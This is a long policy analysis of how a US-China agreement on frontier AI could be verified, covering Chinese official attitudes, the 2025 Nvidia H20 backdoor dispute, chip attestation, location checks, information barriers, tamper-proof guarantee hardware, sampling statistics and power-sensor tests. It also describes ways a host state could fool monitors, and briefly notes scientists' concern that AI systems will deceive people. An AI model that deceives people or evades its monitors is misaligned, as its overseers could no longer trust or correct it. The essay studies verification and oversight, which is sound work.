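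The newest contribution is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, as well as Western researchers such as Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, namely oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these seem close to inspections, cryptographic proofs and checks built into chips or data centres. They stress that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

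The Safe AI Forum also runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of computing's Turing Award. In a statement from Venice in September 2024, members called for research into ways of verifying safety claims while protecting secrets. States would use these first to check AI developers and perhaps later to check each other, through independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips. Chinese scientists thus endorsed chip-based checks, though only as a subject for research and without saying who would design the chips. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, where members discussed the risk that AI systems will deceive people and again urged international cooperation.

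These statements come from a fairly small group of people. Tsinghua's centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, according to the centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Dong, Xiao and Lu each wrote chapters of that report. A growing number of Chinese articles in favour of verification may therefore come from the same few people writing more often.

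### Verification or export controls?

Sceptics suspect that Beijing wants talks more than an agreement. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, sets out their case but does not think cooperation is hopeless. In the sceptics' view, a long negotiation requires little of China, makes it look responsible and may delay binding rules. China may also see proposals for a deal as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise didn't last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

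Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for an official AI dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came partly from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with the Chinese government expect less from official talks than people who have met Chinese scholars.

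A dispute in September 2026 gave the sceptics some support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. He wanted to cooperate with China but keep American restrictions on its chip purchases. China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These reactions suggest that Beijing will treat safety cooperation and chip restrictions as one subject for as long as Americans do. They don't show that China opposes verification, because Amodei had combined his safety proposal with a policy that China was bound to reject.

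The scholars may influence policy without being able to commit anyone to it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network centred on Tsinghua that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Its leading figures include Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Chinese academics often pass ideas to senior officials, but the association's relationship with the government is unclear, and it does not appear to be set up to test Chinese models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backs the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

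Alternatively, China may become interested in verification once it has caught up. Kimmel sees a parallel in China's nuclear policy, where it appears to be building up its forces before negotiating. The Soviet Union took a similar course when it rejected the Baruch Plan. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu observes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of advanced models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and began to say more about it as the gap closed. This explanation fits the official texts at least as well as the sceptical one, since a state that is behind has good reason to oppose both export controls and a cap that would preserve its rival's lead.

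### What would tell these readings apart?

China's reaction to changes in American chip policy would reveal more about its intentions than further speeches about human control, which it would probably make in any case. The sceptics would look right if Beijing lost interest in safety talks after Washington relaxed its controls, and wrong if it kept working on verification after new sanctions. China has bargained over inspections before, so demanding chips in return for access would not in itself be a sign of bad faith, but a government that wanted a bargain would have to say what access it was offering.

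A joint trial would be stronger evidence. Tsinghua and American engineers could test monitoring equipment in a working Chinese data centre that held no military secrets, a step comparable to setting up the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986. China's laws on secrets and data would probably require official approval for such a trial, so it would be evidence of the government's attitude as well as the scholars'.

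An argument over details would also be encouraging. In the test-ban talks, Sha Zukang argued over how many votes should be required to approve an inspection, which suggests that China thought it might face one. If Chinese diplomats dispute who may request a visit to a data centre, or who holds the keys to a monitoring device, they are probably taking verification more seriously than if they only welcome it in principle.

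China's choice of negotiators may also be informative. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department, led the Chinese side at the last official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. It also finds that no Chinese agency has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. The United States has a similar problem. In September 2026 Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue. Beijing may be reluctant, or there may not yet be an agency with both the expertise and the authority to write one.

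## Would China trust verification built into US-designed chips?

Chinese officials have said little about how to verify an AI agreement, but they have talked a lot about whether American chips could let the US government track or disable Chinese computers. In 2025 this led to a public dispute over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Although the dispute had nothing to do with a treaty, it is the best available guide to how China might react to one that relied on verification built into chips. The features that alarmed Chinese officials overlap heavily with those that would let a chip report what it is computing.

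### What Nvidia controls after a sale

Nvidia issues a certificate for each of its recent data-centre chips to authenticate the chip's secret key. Anyone who checks a remote attestation from the chip has to trust that certificate. If Nvidia certified a key that belonged to no real chip, or kept a copy of a real chip's key, signatures made with that key would still look valid.

Nvidia also signs the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Secure boot protects the owner from hackers but also stops the owner from replacing Nvidia's firmware with their own. Nvidia releases much of the firmware only as machine code, which is hard for outsiders to examine.

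Nvidia also runs the online service that checks attestations. Customers can check them on their own computers instead, but they still rely on Nvidia to tell them which firmware versions are genuine and which certificates it has withdrawn.

Suppose a treaty required every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre to sign a weekly log of its operations. American inspectors would welcome Nvidia's control over the chips, because it would make the logs hard for the Chinese host to forge. But the host would see that a company under American law received a regular signal from each chip and had the sole power to change how the chips behaved. Even if Nvidia had hidden nothing in them, it could later sign a firmware update that slowed or stopped them, and the US government might be able to order it to do so.

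A host could reduce this danger by keeping the chips off the internet, installing only updates that its own experts had tested, and sending the logs out over a one-way link. Someone in America would then have trouble reaching the chips to switch them off.

These precautions would not help if the chips needed regular permission to keep working. Some American researchers have proposed licences that work this way. The chip in the earlier example would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. If the agreement collapsed and the United States issued no more licences, every chip of this type in constant use in China would stop within about a month. Russia lost American data and inspections when it suspended New START but kept its missiles, whereas China would lose the use of the computers that run on these chips.

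### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 after the United States restricted exports of better chips in late 2023. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, according to The Standard. In May, while the ban was in force, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, Deutsche Welle reported. The aim was to catch smugglers who took chips to China.

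China's Ministry of State Security issued the first official warning on 21 July. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the ministry wrote that some foreign chips might contain backdoors that their makers could operate by remote signal, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. A White House plan published two days later recommended looking into location checks on advanced chips.

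On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that might have followed were tiny for a company its size. But the summons could lead to a formal security review, which could bar the chip from critical infrastructure.

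Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that nobody should build such features, because hackers would find them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It did not object to optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

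Chinese state media remained suspicious of US-designed chips. *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs", The Standard reported, and an account linked to the state broadcaster claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. In *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, a commentary for the state news agency, Zeng (2025) quoted Nvidia's own warnings about kill switches as evidence against the American bill. Zeng also cited reports that US authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments of servers containing Nvidia chips. The trackers were not part of the chips, but the reports made the general suspicion harder to dismiss.

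The Chinese government published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. In its notice, the regulator relied on the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and on unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were already mature technologies at Nvidia. The experts' supposed claim closely resembles what Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips, had told Reuters a few months before. Foster said that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. He also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

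American research on governing AI through chips probably reached Chinese commentators as well, though they did not always name it. In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion article for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, Durdu wrote that American chips might already contain features for licence locking and usage monitoring. The article attributes this vaguely to "U.S. intelligence insights" and names no study. But the idea was not secret, since the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published a long study of such features in January 2024. Researchers who point out that the hardware for verification largely exists are trying to show that a treaty is practical, but a Chinese security official can read this as an admission that American chips already contain such features.

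The Chinese authorities made foreign chips steadily harder to buy, without publishing a finding against the H20. In August 2025 they questioned large technology companies about their H20 purchases. In September they reportedly told several companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and in November they reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

In January 2026 the United States began licensing the H200, a much better chip than the H20. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong with American licences but without Chinese approval, according to *约60万枚英伟达H200滞留香港待批* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

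### Before Nvidia

China has been suspicious of foreign security hardware for at least twenty years. In the early 2000s, a group of mostly American companies developed the Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that stores cryptographic keys and can attest to what software a computer has started. China's encryption rules largely kept these modules out, and computer makers often shipped machines to China with the module missing or switched off. In 2007, China published the specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which did much the same job with Chinese algorithms.

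China therefore wanted Chinese companies to make the part and Chinese authorities to approve the cryptography, but it did not object to attestation itself. The international standard later changed to allow Chinese algorithms, and a Chinese company now makes modules that follow it.

The suspicion grew much stronger after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked its files. According to the files, the agency had broken into the networks of Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance tools in it. The American network company Cisco had 60 products on the Chinese central government's purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014.

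Chinese regulators then began to demand technology that was "secure and controllable", a phrase that reflected concerns about both spying and reliance on foreign suppliers. Rules for banks issued in 2014 would have required 75 per cent of their computer systems to meet this standard by 2019, and could have forced suppliers to hand over source code. Foreign companies and governments protested that the real aim was to favour Chinese firms, and China suspended the rules in 2015.

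In 2017 Microsoft tried to address this concern by announcing a version of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, developed with a state-owned company. Officials could control its updates and the data it sent out, and could use their own encryption. A Chinese host might ask a chip designer for roughly the same controls under a treaty. China was willing to discuss the Windows version, which suggests that control over updates mattered. But the arrangement did not secure Microsoft's position for long. By the end of 2023, government purchasing guidelines strongly favoured Chinese processors and operating systems.

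### Is a location check a backdoor?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that critics have misunderstood it. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety in Washington, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that a simple timing check would satisfy the bill. In this check, a server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay.

The check works because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Its new owner could delay the reply but not speed it up, and the signature prevents another computer nearby from replying in its place.

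The CAIS Action Fund says that location verification software would place a chip to within about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) estimates about 20 miles at best. The software would not reveal what the chip was computing and could not switch it off. The fund argues that it differs from a backdoor, which is hidden, because everyone would know about the software and the chip's owner would control it.

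This is largely right as a description of the timing check, which needs no hidden access and no power to stop anything. Revealing a location would be a modest loss under a treaty, because the host would have to declare its data centres anyway. It would matter more for a secret site, because a circle with a radius of 50 miles covers only about 0.2 per cent of China's territory, and satellites could search that area for a large source of heat.

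The defence is weaker on what the law would forbid. The fund claims that the bill bans kill switches, but the clause it quotes only stops anyone from reading the bill "as requiring" features that hinder a chip's operation. A company could still add a kill switch, and Congress could require one later. As introduced, the bill also told officials to study further security mechanisms and allowed them to make some compulsory. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Foster said in November 2026 he planned a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. His plan gives some evidence to a Chinese official who suspected in 2025 that tracking would lead to licensing.

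Foster also said that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him that the company could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, but the account is consistent with the company's 2025 statements, which denied that its chips contained a backdoor but did not deny that it could build a tracker.

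That distinction is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Supporters of the bill stress that a software update could add the check, even to existing chips. This makes the bill cheaper to carry out, but it also means that a Chinese buyer can't tell from examining a chip on arrival what a later update might make it do.

Nvidia first planned a location feature that customers could choose to install, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its monitoring software, called Fleet Intelligence, so that customers could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software is open source (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Outsiders can therefore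 study what it collects, which is an improvement on a secret tracker, but they still can't read all the firmware underneath.

Congress may soon require tracking by law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law on 4 December. In its current form, it would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or a system for monitoring inventories.

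China could accept everything the bill's supporters say without accepting the chip features needed to verify a treaty that caps training. The CAIS Action Fund's main reassurance is that the bill verifies where chips are, not what they compute, but a training cap requires a record of what they compute. The inspecting state would want that record to come from firmware the host could not alter, so it would need much of the control over the chips that the timing check does not require.

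### Security or industrial policy?

China may avoid American chips for reasons that more thorough inspections for backdoors wouldn't address. It wants its own chip industry to grow, and it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. The US government didn't need a kill switch to stop sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, and it allowed them again three months later. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

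Chinese leaders have not removed Nvidia's chips on a large scale, as they presumably would if they seriously expected Washington to disable them. By Huxiu's figures, Nvidia still had 34 per cent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's Ascend chips had 28 per cent. In November a journalist asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, had bought several H200s. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the case and criticised American export restrictions instead, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). If the reports are true, at least one sensitive buyer thought the chips were worth the risk.

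China's treatment of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, also looks political. The cyberspace regulator opened a review in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to drop its products. The regulator did not publish the flaws it said it had found. The United States had restricted chip exports to China five months before the review began.

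Protectionism doesn't fully explain why Beijing is holding back the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, either. Chinese chips were in short supply in 2026. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT rose by about 60 per cent in three months, and the national shortfall was on the order of a million chips, according to Huxiu's *美国财政部拟议规则废除算力门槛* (2026). With demand so high, the H200s would have taken few immediate sales from Chinese makers. Holding them back deprives China's own AI companies of chips they badly need.

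China might turn down American chips to make Chinese developers write their software for Chinese ones, which will matter long after the chip shortage ends. The American terms were also unattractive. Washington reviews each sale, limits the number of chips relative to sales in America and takes a 25 per cent cut. Some Chinese officials probably also fear backdoors, and the Snowden files gave them good reason to.

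The timing suggests that dependence and industrial policy mattered more to the purchasing limits than any discovery about the H20. The security ministry's warning and the regulator's summons both came within weeks of Washington's decision to allow sales of the chip to China again, and both agencies favour Chinese products anyway. The fear of backdoors is sincere enough to shape what China buys for its army and government, but officials also find it useful to repeat when they have other reasons to refuse. In July 2026, when the three export control bills moved forward together, the Chinese embassy complained about damage to supply chains and the blocking of Chinese companies. Its statement, as quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), did not mention backdoors, even though one of the bills was the Chip Security Act.

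The difference matters for a treaty because only some of these objections have a technical answer. If Chinese experts could review the firmware, or Chinese officials could veto updates, China would fear hidden control less. But it would still not want to depend on Nvidia for its computing.

### What is left if China makes its own chips?

A feature in American chips can verify a cap only if most of the host's computing power is American. Suppose China had 100,000 Nvidia chips that signed logs and 200,000 Chinese chips that did not. Huxiu puts Huawei's 910C at 60 to 70 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip similar to the one in the earlier example. At 65 per cent, the Chinese chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 22 days. The Nvidia chips' logs would be accurate, but they would provide almost no evidence of whether China was keeping to the cap.

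American chips would still matter for a few years. China has a large stock of them, and Chinese makers are short of advanced memory and factory capacity. An agreement signed soon could use logs to verify the existing Nvidia chips and inspections to verify the Chinese ones. But the stock will age, and the pending American bills would shrink it faster. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, and the defence bill would bar sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months.

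Huawei could build the same reporting features into its own chips. The history of the Trusted Cryptography Module suggests that China would find this much easier to accept. The United States would then have to decide whether to trust logs signed with keys that Huawei had issued. If Huawei secretly kept copies of the keys, it could sign false logs to hide a prohibited training run.

Under a reciprocal agreement, China would face the same problem when it inspected American data centres, where American companies designed most of the chips. Because Nvidia controls its chips' keys and firmware, China would find logs from those data centres much less convincing than Americans would find logs from Nvidia chips in China. American debates about chip security rarely consider this case, because export controls don't require China to verify anything in the US.

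A chip is also hard for two countries to control jointly. It contains tens of billions of transistors, its designer's most valuable secrets and firmware that changes every few months. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei would readily show all of that to engineers from the other country. The two governments might find it easier to agree on a separate, much simpler device that they design together and attach to whatever chips the host uses.

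## Can rivals build checking hardware that both trust?

Russia and the United States have tried to design a device of this kind before, to check plutonium instead of chips. In 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, which looked for a way to let international inspectors monitor plutonium from weapons programmes. The inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but its exact composition was secret. The experts first looked for an instrument that could take any measurement it liked without picking up anything classified. They found none, according to Shea in *The Trilateral Initiative*. (Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project.)

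They settled for an *information barrier*, a closed system that measures a secret object and shows only pass or fail. Theirs checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (which they defined as at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Detectors inside the system measured gamma rays and neutrons, and the system compared the results with unclassified thresholds. Inspectors saw only a green or red light for each check. The system shut down if anyone opened it.

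The parties then had to decide who would supply the box. If the host supplied it, inspectors would worry that it showed green for anything. If the IAEA supplied it, American and Russian security officers would examine it by methods they wouldn't disclose. If the officers approved it, the agency would then have to make sure they hadn't altered it, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021). If they rejected it, they might not explain why, or even give it back.

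The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. In 2002 their working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle to inspections. This was somewhat optimistic, since Mayhew writes that they were still debating how to authenticate the equipment. By then both governments had lost interest, and they ended the project that year. American and Russian laboratories kept working on a prototype, and by 2010, 14 years into the effort, their demonstrations had satisfied Russian security officials that it leaked nothing. The IAEA had still not authenticated it.

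Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, and had the advantage of being allies. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, so the design could not contain secrets, and engineers from both countries could study all of it. They built a battery-powered information barrier from ordinary commercial components. It checked only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold. They wrote the software twice, in a high-level and a low-level programming language, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014.

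Even so, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, describes the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in practice. It adds that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping track of it is elaborate and slow. In a 2010 exercise, British hosts would not explain how their containers were made or give Norwegian inspectors plans of the building. The inspectors could not rule out that the hosts might fool the detector from outside, and they left without a workable inspection plan. A monitoring device in a data centre would have the same weakness if inspectors did not know which cables carried the important traffic.

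### Taps and sensors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI, each of which could ideally detect violations without the others. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three need no shared hardware, and a large AI project has hundreds of staff who might reveal a violation. However, a state could involve only a few loyal people in the violation.

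A network tap copies data travelling between chips or servers so that analysts can compare it with the work the host has declared. A link between servers carries roughly 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the tap would have to process the data immediately or save only random samples. A tap between individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would have to modify proprietary connections that run about ten times as fast. If the traffic is encrypted, the host must make the keys available for the analysis.

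Power sensors measure how hard the chips are working. From the readings, inspectors can estimate the total number of operations and check whether the declared jobs account for it. A match doesn't show that the declarations are true, so the states would also need to re-run jobs on secured chips, as described earlier.

The estimates would be imprecise. In a data centre with a hundred thousand of the chips in the earlier example, a 10 per cent error could hide the work of ten thousand chips, enough to reach the cap in about 290 days. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices best suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

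External devices have a large practical advantage, because states could add them to existing chips from any maker without replacing them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each. A sensor can also be simple, since it doesn't have to compete on speed. Its designers could publish everything about it, and the host could scan it, oversee its manufacture and keep it off the internet. But precise measurements might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. Putting one on each rack of servers instead would be cheaper but less accurate.

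### Who can change the rules?

A more ambitious proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, openly designed chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could confirm that a training run stayed under the cap without revealing the exact number of operations. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

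The guarantee processor's firmware contains its rules, so whoever can approve new firmware, whether the chip's owner alone or a group of states, can change them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving several major powers a signing key each and requiring all of them to sign every update. No state could then add a rule that disabled its rivals' chips without their consent.

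Old firmware has to expire, perhaps after three months, or states could avoid a new rule by not installing the update that contains it. But if the states couldn't agree on the next update, every chip would stop working when the current firmware expired. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require fewer states to approve an extension of the current firmware than to approve an update.

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each held a key. If one signature were enough for an extension, any of them could sign a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures, any two of the three could withhold theirs to extract concessions from the third. Voting has a similar problem. If an update needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to be sure of blocking it, and each major power would presumably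 insist on having that many. China made a similar demand when it sought a higher threshold for test-ban inspections.

Splitting the keys protects against a harmful update, but not against a flaw that was in the hardware from the beginning. States would also have to trust how the device was designed and made.

### Joint manufacture and random destruction

An open design helps because any state's engineers can look for weaknesses. But reviewers of a finished design can miss a subtle weakness, so Aarne and Petrie think suspicious states may insist on designing some parts together from scratch. Each side would then have to justify every choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie consider joint design especially important for the enclosure, because engineers have better methods for proving that a chip's logic is correct than for proving that a box resists tampering.

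States would also have to watch the factory, because it might not build the design they had agreed on. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, on-site staff from each major bloc, and machines that can make a different chip only with international authorisation. The finished chips would go to randomly chosen test centres and then to randomly chosen buyers, so anyone who altered a batch would find it hard to steer it to a particular data centre.

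Finally, examiners would take apart a random sample of the finished devices and compare them with the design. Nobody would have to use a device that the other side has had in its laboratory, which avoids the problem the IAEA faced with returned equipment. Each state could commit to a secret random number before both revealed them, and the two numbers together would determine the sample, so that neither state could steer the choice.

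Suppose a factory makes 10,000 monitoring devices and someone has altered 1 per cent of them. (The Trilateral Initiative also used 1 per cent as an informal benchmark, on the view that diverting that share of the monitored material could be strategically important.) The chance that the first device examined is sound is 0.99. The chance that all of the first 300 are sound is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so the examiners have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. Examining 300 devices is much less likely to expose a cheat who needs to alter only a few.

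| Altered devices among 10,000 | Chance that 300 examinations miss them all | Examinations needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | about 300 |
| 10 | 74% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |

Sampling reassures the inspecting state more than the host. A host would need to alter many devices to hide a training run above the cap, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. A host that fears theft would therefore have to rely mainly on controlling what can leave the building.

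The cost depends on what the examiners destroy. If each device includes a $30,000 AI chip, 300 examinations would destroy $9 million of chips, or 3 per cent of the batch. Examining simple external sensors would cost far less. The sample needn't grow much with the number of devices. If 1 per cent of a million devices had been altered, 300 examinations would also have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the alteration. The laboratory work may cost more than the devices, because an advanced chip can have up to 100 layers that examiners must strip away and photograph one by one. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand, and doing the most expensive imaging on only some of those. At that rate, if 1,000 devices had been altered, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them would be examined.

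These figures assume that examiners can recognise an altered device. If they recognised only one in five, the chance that 300 examinations would miss all the altered devices in the first example would rise from 5 per cent to about 55 per cent. If their microscopes could not show a particular change, they would miss it every time, however many devices they destroyed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey's examples of such changes include tiny alterations to the chemical treatment of the silicon and the substitution of a different chip inside the package.

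Sampling also won't find a weakness in the agreed design, because a device with that weakness would still match the design. Someone could tamper with a device after the sampling, so inspectors would still need seals, cameras and later visits.

### A checking unit for each state

If joint design proves too difficult, each state could supply its own processor. Aarne and Petrie describe two processors, one from each bloc, that do the same check and must produce the same result. If the host rigged its processor to approve a forbidden training run, the inspecting state's processor would give a different result. Under a reciprocal agreement, both states would have this protection against false approval.

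But both processors have to read the data they are checking. A rival state's processor would sit in the host's data centre with access to the host's models, and might secretly record or transmit them. Each additional state that insisted on its own processor would add another possible leak. The states would also have to trust whatever compared the results, and the enclosure around it. If the chips stopped automatically whenever the results differed, either state could stop them by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

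Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to reduce the danger of leaks. It sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. A processor that the inspecting state trusts reads the traffic and computes *hashes*, which are short fingerprints of the data. It sends only these to the inspecting state, through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light, gives the host a copy of everything in that fibre, so the host can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The host also controls the timing of the signal, so that the processor can't pass on secrets by varying the gaps between messages. The inspecting state has its own splitter to check that the host hasn't changed the hashes.

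Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random, and the host must give the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one false record.

This is a clever answer to the old argument over who supplies the hardware, because neither state has to trust a processor the other supplied. But both would still have to trust the secure facility. It also covers only what enters and leaves the data centre, so a host could do forbidden training inside and smuggle out the result, for example by hiding it in small variations in a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a very large data centre could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They expect the leak to shrink as developers learn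 to make a model's answers exactly reproducible.

### Prototypes and tests

The most complete test so far used a very simple device. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson then fitted a program to recordings of permitted work only, such as answering users' requests, so that it would flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in any of five ways. In a continuous trial, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

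Scaling this up would be hard. One false alarm isn't enough to estimate a rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. To reduce that number, they could set a stricter threshold or combine readings from many chips. Kimpson used a very small AI model and didn't test a host that kept adjusting its disguise in response to the detector. A host might also fear that about 200,000 readings a second would reveal more than whether the chip was training. If so, the sensor would need an information barrier of its own.

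The weakest point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the host's own chips. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of this recording could keep the detector from spotting training later. In one test, it missed all the training that ran alongside permitted work, with no sign that anything was wrong. The Trilateral experts avoided a similar problem by deciding not to compare containers with a template of a particular warhead, partly because inspectors would have struggled to confirm that the template was genuine.

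The main alternative is to teach a program to recognise AI training, using examples that the inspecting state makes on its own chips. According to Kimpson, two other teams tested this approach in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using the chips' internal readings. Detection fell below 50 per cent when training was disguised in some ways that were not in the examples, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 per cent with a second test.

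The more elaborate devices are further behind. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway in software, but they think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an engineering study, lists the secure enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects. Baker and colleagues think no one yet knows how to prove from network traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

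Research on this hardware has had little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware work from a 2025 announcement. Larger grants would speed up the engineering, but a device that American and European researchers build on their own would not be jointly designed. For that, Chinese engineers would have to take part before the design was settled.

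### Reporting or stopping

Some proposals would let a device stop a chip as well as report on it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes remote controls that would let an international council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. FlexHEGs could block forbidden work automatically. If they only reported on a chip's use, the owner could still run anything, and other states would have to respond to a violation with sanctions or other penalties.

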